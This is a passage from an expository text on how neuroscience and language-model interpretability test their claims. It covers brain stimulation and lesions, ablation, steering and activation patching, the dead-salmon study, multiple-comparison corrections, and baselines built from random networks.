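A feature could fire exactly when a concept is present and still have no effect on what the model does. Suppose two units always take the same value, 1 for sentences about sport and 0 for all others, and the model's answer depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit would classify every sentence correctly. More recordings would not reveal that the unit has no effect, because a model whose answer depended on the first unit instead would produce the same activations and answers. An intervention would distinguish the two models. If a researcher sets the first unit to 0 during a sentence about sport and leaves the second unchanged, the answer changes only in the model that depends on the first unit.

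Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. Natural inputs make activations vary only in certain directions. In the example, the two units always rise and fall together, so the data contain no information about what happens when one moves alone. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction absent from the data, no statistic computed from the recorded activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of its effect, unless the researcher already knows enough about the form of the model's computation to rule out the alternatives. This limitation applies to the decoder's dictum because it relies on recordings alone.

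### Lesions and stimulation in people

The oldest causal evidence about the brain comes from injuries. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These people have severely impaired language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs remain largely intact. A scan showing that these areas respond more to sentences than to made-up words could not have established which abilities depend on them.

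Injuries make poor experiments, though, because strokes do not follow the borders of functional areas and brains reorganise afterwards. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that people who lose a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal abilities with the other one. An ability that survives damage may therefore have depended on the lost tissue before the injury.

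In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the scalp induces a brief current in the cortex beneath it. The effect is reversible, so researchers can compare the same healthy person with and without the disturbance. But it weakens quickly with depth, so the face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is largely out of reach.

Surgeons implant electrodes in the brains of some people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. These electrodes can reach the fusiform gyrus, and researchers can pass a small current through them. In one patient, Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated two fusiform sites that responded more to faces than to other things. The patient reported that the face in front of him became distorted, while other objects looked much the same. Sham stimulation, in which the researchers only pretended to switch on the current,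 had no such effect.

A later study, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, covered more sites. The researchers stimulated 52 in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective, while patients looked at a face. Patients reported distortion only when the current was real, and only at some of the face-selective sites. Selectivity therefore helped predict where stimulation would have an effect, but did not guarantee one. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they worked at the bedside with limited equipment and time. Stimulation can also disrupt recognition. The review *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes a few patients who suddenly could not tell whose face they were seeing during stimulation of face-selective regions, mainly on the right side.

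These effects are harder to attribute to specific tissue. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, researchers stimulated four face-selective regions in one patient while recording from others. Stimulating any of the four reduced face-selective activity in distant regions, including some in the opposite hemisphere. A patient's distorted perception could therefore come from a region far from the electrode. The current also affects all the cells near the electrode at once, whatever they respond to most. Stimulation can show that a region matters for seeing faces, but not that the brain uses the pattern a decoder detects there.

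### Training people to produce a pattern

Decoded neurofeedback comes closer to testing the pattern itself, because people learn to produce the activity that a decoder detects. In the best-known experiment, Shibata and colleagues (2011) showed a small group of volunteers gratings with three different tilts. They trained a decoder on activity in V1 and V2, much as Kamitani and Tong had done, and chose one tilt as the target. Over several days of training, the participants lay in the scanner without seeing any gratings and tried to make a disc on the screen grow by somehow changing their brain activity. The disc's size depended on how strongly the decoder's output favoured the target tilt, and participants were paid more when the disc was bigger.

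Participants learned to enlarge the disc without realising what it measured. Afterwards, they were better at recognising gratings with the target tilt, but not those with the other two tilts. The pattern therefore came before the change in perception, whereas in an ordinary decoding study the stimulus causes the pattern.

The experiment leaves some doubt about what caused the change. The decoder's output is based on weighted sums of voxel values, and many different patterns of neural activity give the same sums. Participants may also have raised the output with a strategy that involved other brain areas. Because the researchers measured perception after days of training, the result is evidence about learning and doesn't establish that the brain uses the decoder's pattern when a person looks at a grating.

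### Removing, adding and swapping activations

Researchers can change a network's activations directly and exactly. To remove a concept, they project out its direction:

**h′ = h − (h·v)v**

Here h is the activation vector, v is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and h·v measures how far h extends along v. After the subtraction, the activation's component along v is zero for every input.

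The choice of which direction to project out matters, as it did for concept vectors. In the earlier two-channel example, the activations are (s + d, d) for topic s and length d. Projecting out the best probe's weights (1, −1) leaves both channels at s/2 + d, so the old probe fails, but a new one could still recover some of the topic. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) leaves (0, d), which contains the length but none of the topic.

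Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed such leftovers by repeating the projection, in a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, projected out its direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how much worse the language model became at predicting words. Removing any direction can do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A probe's accuracy was a poor indicator of how much the model depended on the property. However, repeating the projection can also remove other information. In the two-channel example, a second round would remove the direction (1, 1), leaving both units at zero and erasing the length as well.

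Steering adds a direction instead:

**h′ = h + αv**

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If adding a "sport" direction makes a model write about football, the direction can influence the output. Researchers mostly steer models to change their behaviour, and sometimes to test whether a model can report a concept they have inserted.

Swapping, usually called activation patching, replaces some of the activations for one input with those for another. Han and colleagues use pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, such as "the key" and "the keys", which call for "is" and "are". The procedure has three steps:

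1. Run the model on "the keys" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "the key", but replace the activations of the chosen neurons with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the model now prefers "are".

Researchers can record the values of some neurons while a network processes a singular sentence, then insert them while it processes a plural one. If the output changes to singular, those neurons can carry the difference between singular and plural to the output. Each inserted value is one that the network produces on a real input, which isn't guaranteed with steering. Neuroscientists have no way to copy a person's brain activity from one moment and insert it in another.

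### A language localizer for language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a standard brain-imaging experiment to language models, then added an intervention that nobody could perform on a person. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer, a short scan that compares brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. The researchers gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long. They recorded each unit's activation at the output of every layer and used a t-test to rank the units by how reliably their activation was higher for sentences. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 candidate units. The researchers called the top-ranked units, up to 1% of the total, the model's language network.

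They then ablated (switched off) these units in ten of the models. As a control, they ablated the same number of units, drawn at random from the rest of the model, and averaged the results over three draws. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which measure knowledge of grammar, and on GLUE, which covers broader language understanding.

Ablating just 0.125% of the units, or about 164 in a model of that size, clearly lowered scores on all three. The effect was 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% of the units ablated, models could no longer continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units ablated it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". Within GLUE, performance fell far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether it is positive or negative than on two tasks about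 what follows from a sentence.

Like the brain's language areas, the selected units responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences with made-up words, and least to scrambled made-up words. They also predicted fMRI responses to sentences better than random units did, but only when the sets were small. In permutation tests, the advantage was no longer significant for sets larger than 0.0625% of units in one dataset and 0.25% in the other.

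This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the localizer selected units using only their activations, and the ablation then tested what those units were for. But the random control units matched the language units in number, not in layer or normal activity level, and either difference could account for some of the damage.

The comparison with aphasia also fails on an important point. A person with damaged language areas can still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. Since language models receive everything as text, the ablation could not show that the units serve only language.

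### Choosing units by activity or by effect

The same method worked less well outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers, one comparing hard with easy arithmetic and one comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The second is a standard way to find brain areas involved in theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people think. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for theory of mind.

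A follow-up by some of the same researchers had more negative results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. They ablated the 1% of units that each localizer ranked highest and compared the damage with that from ablating random units, drawn 15 times, and the 1% of units least active during the task. Ablating the top units did no more damage than ablating these controls. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating units from the arithmetic localizer impaired performance more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

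These localizers may have been too narrow. The theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories of each kind, and the arithmetic one covers only addition and subtraction. That is enough to find an area in a brain, where neighbouring cells often do similar work, but it may not be enough to pick out individual units across a whole network. A unit can also be more active during a task without contributing to the answer.

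Han and colleagues avoided this last problem by choosing neurons for their estimated effect instead of their activity. For each pair of inputs, let a be a neuron's activation on the original, a′ its activation on the altered version, and L the model's preference for one answer over the other. The estimated effect of swapping the neuron is

**(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a**

where the last factor, the gradient, is how much L changes per small change in a. If a neuron goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and its gradient is −3, the estimate is −1.5. A single backward calculation gives the gradient for every neuron at once.

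They applied this to 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from altered inputs, then measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
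| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The language result differs strikingly from that of AlKhamissi and colleagues. When Han and colleagues disabled language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but their reasoning was hardly affected, although the reasoning tasks were also in words. The results probably differ because the two studies used different comparisons to find language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with made-up words, which may pick out many units that a model needs to process any text, whereas comparing "the key" with "the keys" picks out neurons for one grammatical decision.

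Tasks of the same kind share vocabulary, which could also make them share neurons. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

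### When two parts do the same job

Even an exact intervention can support two incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two parts of the network, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

An explanation of this network is a list of the parts that matter. A common test is to hold every part outside the list at 0 and see whether the output stays right. With B held at 0, the output equals A, which equals X, so "only A matters" passes. "Only B matters" passes in the same way. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't help. It rules out the correct one, that both A and B matter, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

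Ablating one part at a time is just as misleading. If a researcher sets only A to 0, the output doesn't change because B still carries the input. The same happens in reverse if the researcher sets only B to 0, so neither part appears to matter.

The solution is to set each part separately to a value it would not otherwise have:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
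| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation predicts every column. Setting A to 1 is the same as patching in its activation from an input where X is 1, so activation patching can identify the correct explanation here. The direction of the patch matters, though. Copying A's value from an input where X is 0 into a run where X is 1 does not change the output, because B is still 1.

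Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the effect. It is easy to resolve in a network with two parts. In a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them.

Some networks also compensate for damage. Suppose component A copies a value X, component B computes X − A, and the output is A + B. Normally B is 0 and appears to do nothing. If a researcher sets A to 0, B becomes X and the output stays the same. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this kind of self-repair in a language model and called it the hydra effect. It resembles recovery from brain damage, but it happens within a single run, without any change to the weights. As with brain injuries in people, a model that still works after an ablation may normally rely on the part it has lost.

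### Interventions that create their own effect

The opposite mistake is to find an effect that has little to do with how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a single direction instead of swapping whole units.

In a simple example, a network has three units. The first and second both copy X, and the third is always 0. The output is the first unit plus twice the third, so the second has no effect on it, and the third would affect it only if it changed. A researcher tests a direction that points equally along the second and third units. These units are (0, 0) when X is 0 and (1, 0) when X is 1, so the direction carries information about X. The researcher then runs the network with X = 0 but replaces the value along this direction with its value from X = 1. This moves the two units from (0, 0) to (0.5,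 0.5), and the change in the third unit raises the output from 0 to 1, as if X had changed.

The network never uses this direction, even though it appears to control the output. The direction gets its information from the second unit, which has no effect on the output, and its effect from the third, which carries no information. Swapping both units completely shows this, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. A direction is suspect if its effect disappears when the researcher swaps more of the activations.

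In this example, the intervention works by giving a unit a value it never normally has. Strong steering risks doing the same. The topic normally did not affect the earlier unit, which output x₁ − x₂ − 5, or zero if that was negative. Steering that pushes x₁ − x₂ to 8 makes the unit output 3, and the topic then affects the network's answer.

Guo and colleagues measured how far they could steer along sparse-autoencoder features before predictions based on small changes failed. Like Han and colleagues, they used gradients to predict the effects. When they steered in proportion to the highest activation observed for a feature, nearly all the predictions had the right sign. At five times that strength, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half its size. A behaviour that appears only under very strong steering is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does on ordinary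 text.

### Good detectors and effective controls

Researchers often choose sparse-autoencoder features by how well their activity tracks a behaviour, then steer or ablate those features to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this practice on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, but the averages are consistent with it. For features chosen by the statistical method, the steering effect predicted from the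 gradient was typically only 3% to 5% of what a linear probe's coefficient implied.

The probes also correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for gradients. That looks worse than guessing, but the comparison is slightly unfair. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that fired earlier in the text, and the researchers counted this as an error. Probes that averaged over tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

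The difference affects which features a researcher would choose. Guo and colleagues used gradients to select up to ten features per task. In every model and task, ablating these features changed the answers to new prompts more than ablating features chosen by correlation or probe coefficients. Gradients also did better than the statistical method from the Turkish example in three of the four models. The study covered one layer per model and measured only the probability of a known answer, so it is weaker evidence about broad behaviours such as honesty. But Guo and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), which also found that the features that best track a concept are seldom the ones that best control the output.

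Such interventions are rare, but *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports one. It ablated neurons in Llama 3 that had been identified as important for each part of speech. This changed the part of speech in 59.2% of cases for adjectives, 46.3% for verbs and 22.3% for nouns, compared with 4% to 5% for random neurons. Random neurons are a weak baseline, however, because most neurons in a large model have little to do with any one property. A comparison with neurons chosen by gradient would be a harder test.

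## Chance results and the controls against them

Anyone who tests enough voxels, units or features will find some that seem to track a concept just by chance. Interventions have the same problem, because a researcher who ablates enough units will find a few that seem to matter. Researchers therefore need to know what results their method produces when there is nothing to find.

### The dead salmon

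In 2009, psychologists Bennett, Baird and colleagues illustrated the problem with a dead fish in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put an 18-inch salmon in a 1.5-tesla scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, in 12 blocks of four with 12 seconds of rest after each. They asked the salmon to work out what emotion each person was feeling, a task they later gave to human volunteers.

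For each voxel, they tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the photographs had no effect. Several voxels in the salmon's brain cavity met both criteria, forming a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres, as did a smaller group in its spinal column.

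When the researchers then corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. They were arguing against uncorrected statistics, not against fMRI. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that is funny at first and then thought-provoking. The Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how people think about such corrections.

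### Counting the tests

If a researcher runs 1,000 independent tests where there is no effect and accepts every p-value below 0.05, she should expect about 50 false positives. Even with a stricter limit of 0.001, testing each of the 130,000 voxels in a typical brain scan would give about 130 false positives. Testing only the 60,000 or so voxels inside a human brain would give about 60.

Ignoring small clusters does not reliably solve this problem, though many researchers hoped it would. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, partly because the software blurs the images before analysis, so false positives tend to form clusters too. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation by Vul and colleagues in which a limit of 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels produced "active" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

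There are two common ways to correct for multiple tests. The first limits the chance of getting even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the limit by the number of tests, so with a limit of 5%, each of 1,000 tests needs a p-value below 0.00005. The second limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. This method misses fewer real effects but accepts more false ones.

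Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.6. Four are below 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01, so only the first passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It accepts the largest p-value within its limit, here the third (0.025 against 0.03), and all the smaller ones.

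All the major fMRI software packages included some form of correction for multiple comparisons by then, but many researchers didn't use it. Bennett and colleagues checked 490 studies from 2008 in five journals and found that 347 (71%) had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

### False-discovery control for features

Sparse autoencoders create the same problem in interpretability. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a link with sentiment and none is linked to it, about 1,638 will still have p-values below 0.05.

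Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used decoys to control the false discovery rate. The features came from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The labels marked 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. This choice didn't use the labels, so it could not favour features that happened to match them.

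The method generates a decoy, called a knockoff, for each feature. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real features but have no connection with the labels beyond what the real features already provide. A linear classifier then receives all 1,024 columns, and each feature gets the score

**W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|**

An irrelevant feature is as likely to get a negative score as a positive one. The number of features below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features are above t. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method chooses the smallest t for which

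**(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1**

Here t was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest don't. The method can't support the second claim, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. The 10% limit on false discoveries also requires decoys that match the distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a Gaussian distribution, but autoencoder features are never negative and are often zero. One of the highest-scoring features, for example, was active on only 5.2% of the sentences.

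### Selecting and testing on the same data

In 2009, Vul et al. and Kriegeskorte et al. drew attention to another mistake, called circular analysis or double dipping. It happens when researchers use the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it.

Suppose a researcher scans 20 people and looks for voxels whose activity correlates with a personality score. Suppose also that none of her 10,000 voxels is really related to the score. By chance, about 26 will have a correlation above 0.6. If she selects those voxels and reports their average correlation, it has to be above 0.6. In 20 new people, the average for the same voxels would be close to zero. Correcting for multiple comparisons would make her less likely to select unrelated voxels. But even when an effect is real, selecting the voxels with the highest correlations favours those in which noise exaggerated it.

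The selection can be less obvious. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find that a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active. Neurons that were quiet partly by chance will tend to be more active the next time even if the manipulation did nothing.

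Researchers may also do this without realising it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study that openly stated, "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves", meaning after its researchers had seen where the conditions differed. More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first.

The remedy is to select on one set of data and test on another, or to select by a criterion unrelated to the result. Kamitani and Tong used the second method, choosing voxels by their response to dots with no orientation.

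Network researchers risk circularity when they train a probe at every layer and report only the best result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of them contains the property, and the test set has 100 sentences. Each probe's accuracy will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of sentences and reporting its accuracy on another.

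### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well a decoder would do if the activity had no relation to the labels. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels among the trials, reruns the whole analysis, including training, and records the accuracy. If 12 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The 13 and the 1,000 each include an extra 1 because the true order is one of the possible orders.

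The test can also correct for multiple comparisons. If the researcher has trained a decoder at thousands of places in the brain, she records only the highest accuracy from each shuffle. A result must exceed 95% of these maxima. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for correlations between neighbouring voxels, so it is less likely to miss real effects.

The shuffling has to fit the design of the experiment. If trials in the same run resemble each other, for example, the researcher should usually shuffle labels within each run. Even then, a significant result shows only that the activity and the labels are related, and the relation may be due to something incidental, such as sentence length.

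### Probes that memorise

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how easily a probe does this. For a part-of-speech probe, the researcher gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be tag 7 and "run" always tag 3. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Its selectivity is

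**selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task**

Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random tags, while another scores 95% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, against 25 for the second. Its accuracy is weaker evidence that the network has organised words by part of speech, because the probe could have learned the tags for most words individually.

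A permutation test shuffles the labels occurrence by occurrence, which leaves nothing to learn, so the probe's accuracy on new examples falls to chance. In a control task, the same words appear with the same tags in the training and test data, so a probe that can memorize those tags does well.

However, a selective probe can work even on an untrained network, because the network's activations still depend on its input, which contains a lot of information. To find out what training added, researchers have to change the network instead of the labels.

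### Networks with random weights

The simplest control is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises their result as showing that the maps can still look plausible after this randomisation. For instance, a map that mostly follows the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the network has learned.

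Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared autoencoders trained on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals
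- a model randomised in the same way except for its embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens at the start, and the matching weights at its output
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred

The last version was a control in which the same word no longer had a consistent vector. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and another language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most. They showed this second model passages with some tokens marked and asked which markings matched the feature. The feature got a high score if the model could use the explanation to answer correctly.

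In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. On measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than either was to the control. In smaller models, the random networks scored relatively worse. In an earlier study of one-layer transformers, such scores also separated trained models from random ones.

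The features differed between random and trained networks, though. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens but still had a good explanation.

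One feature from a fully randomised model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explanation described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. A reader who saw only the explanation might wrongly think the network had a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues' result is about average scores, which count a feature that detects one token as much as a more abstract one. They therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They suggest that text is already sparse, because most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. This could also explain why another team found a clear difference between trained and random chess models, since useful concepts in chess may not be sparse.

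### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

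The third version did nearly as well as a normal autoencoder on activations from Gemma 2 2B. Its features scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal autoencoder. It also did at least as well in a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

This version is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. That is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. The versions with completely fixed parts did clearly worse on some tests. With one type of autoencoder, they accounted for 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for normal training. With another, fixing the directions lowered the editing score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

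More worryingly, when a single feature was used to detect a concept such as sentiment, an autoencoder with fixed random directions had an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as a normal one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. Picking the best of 73,728 features raises the multiple-comparisons problem again, and a high score for that feature is little evidence of how the others were learned.

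### Testing probes against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researchers calculate a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. They repeat the analysis on B networks with the same design and random weights, and calculate

**p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)**

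They used 100 random networks. If four of them match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05. If five do, it is 6/101, or 0.059. The trained network therefore has to beat at least 96 of the 100 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first experiment tested whether BERT's layers contain information about sentiment. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged BERT's vectors over each one and trained a linear probe at each layer. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes trained on the random networks.

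A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector, so the average vector depends on which words a sentence contains. "Terrible" and "wonderful" shift the average in different directions, and the probe can learn which direction goes with which sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a test can miss a modest advantage.

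In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech for the words in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and these were the only layers where it was significantly better than in the random networks. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, the other layers would have shown large effects too.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave Pythia-160m place names and trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for, was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model did slightly better than this baseline. By its final layers the difference was about 25 times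 the standard deviation of the random networks' scores, which makes chance an implausible explanation. The multiple is this high because the random networks' scores were very similar, and the improvement itself was small.

The paper warns against treating a strong random baseline as an error. The layers where BERT failed the part-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Guessing is the right baseline for testing whether the information is present, and random networks are the right one for measuring how much training has added.

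The researcher's choice of which parts to randomise determines what counts as "added". Pythia's embeddings are a product of training, so the R² of 0.45 includes things the model learned. Keeping the embeddings shows what the later layers contribute, but the researcher has to randomise everything to see what training contributes as a whole.

Researchers can build null models for other questions by randomising a single layer or rotating all the activation vectors. Rotation makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives the same sums. But it changes the values of individual units, so it can test the claim that a concept belongs to particular units.

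Testing several layers also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach, so 100 are too few. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer networks. A permutation test that records only the highest accuracy works the same way.

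Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. It would not show which explanation is right for the earlier network with two pathways that do the same job. Methods based on intervention can also produce false positives. The paper cites work by Sutter and colleagues showing that causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can produce explanations even for random networks.

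### Null models for brains

Brain researchers can't run the equivalent of this test, because it would need a living brain with the same anatomy, blood supply and sensory input but random connections. Researchers can also test partly trained networks. If developers save a model's weights during training, a researcher can see when a probe's accuracy first exceeds its accuracy on the untrained model. She can also draw as many sets of random weights as she needs without training any of them, and 20 are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

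The dead salmon was a kind of null model, since it could not have been thinking about the photographs. It could reveal false positives from scanner noise and poor statistics, but not those caused by a living body's heartbeat, breathing or movement, so a result from a human scan would need to pass a stricter test.

Neuroscientists mostly rely on shuffling labels and on comparing different people, or the same people before and after they learn something. They can also apply a decoder to the stimulus, as Kamitani and Tong did with the pixels of their gratings. The decoder failed on the pixels, so its success on V1 was not simply due to information it could already read from the image. This control partly substitutes for a random network, although it can't show which changes to the signal between the eye and the cortex depend on learning.

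Another option is to test a finding against a benchmark model, which simulates data with the brain's known properties but without the proposed new one. Rubinov (2023) recommends this in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*. Network neuroscience studies the brain as a set of connected regions or cells, and Rubinov estimates that more than three thousand of its studies in a decade presented existing knowledge as new discovery through circular reasoning. Like a random network, a benchmark model helps separate a new finding from what was already there. But a random network automatically keeps the architecture and input of the original, while the builder of a benchmark has to decide which known properties of the brain to include. If the builder leaves out the property that produces the effect, the effect will still look like a discovery.

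## What counts as ground truth

Null models show what a method finds when there is nothing to find. To learn whether a method finds what is there, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what a decoder is supposed to recover. They can check a decoder against three different things:

- **The input:** what the researcher presented, such as a tilted grating or a sentence about cooking.
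- **The inner state:** what the brain or network was doing at the time, such as attending to one of two gratings.
- **The mechanism:** the steps that led from the input to the response, and the parts that carried them out.

Knowing what a system computes, how it computes it, or what it is built from does not settle the other two. For example, anyone can check that a cash register adds up prices correctly, but it could work in decimal or binary, with gears or silicon circuits, and the total would be the same.

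Most decoding and probing studies check their results only against properties of the input. Haxby and colleagues used the categories of objects in the pictures people saw, and Ravichander and colleagues used the tense of the sentences given to a network. Researchers use such labels because they chose the stimuli and so know the labels are correct. But accuracy measured this way shows only that activity varies with the stimulus, which is also true of activity in the retina.

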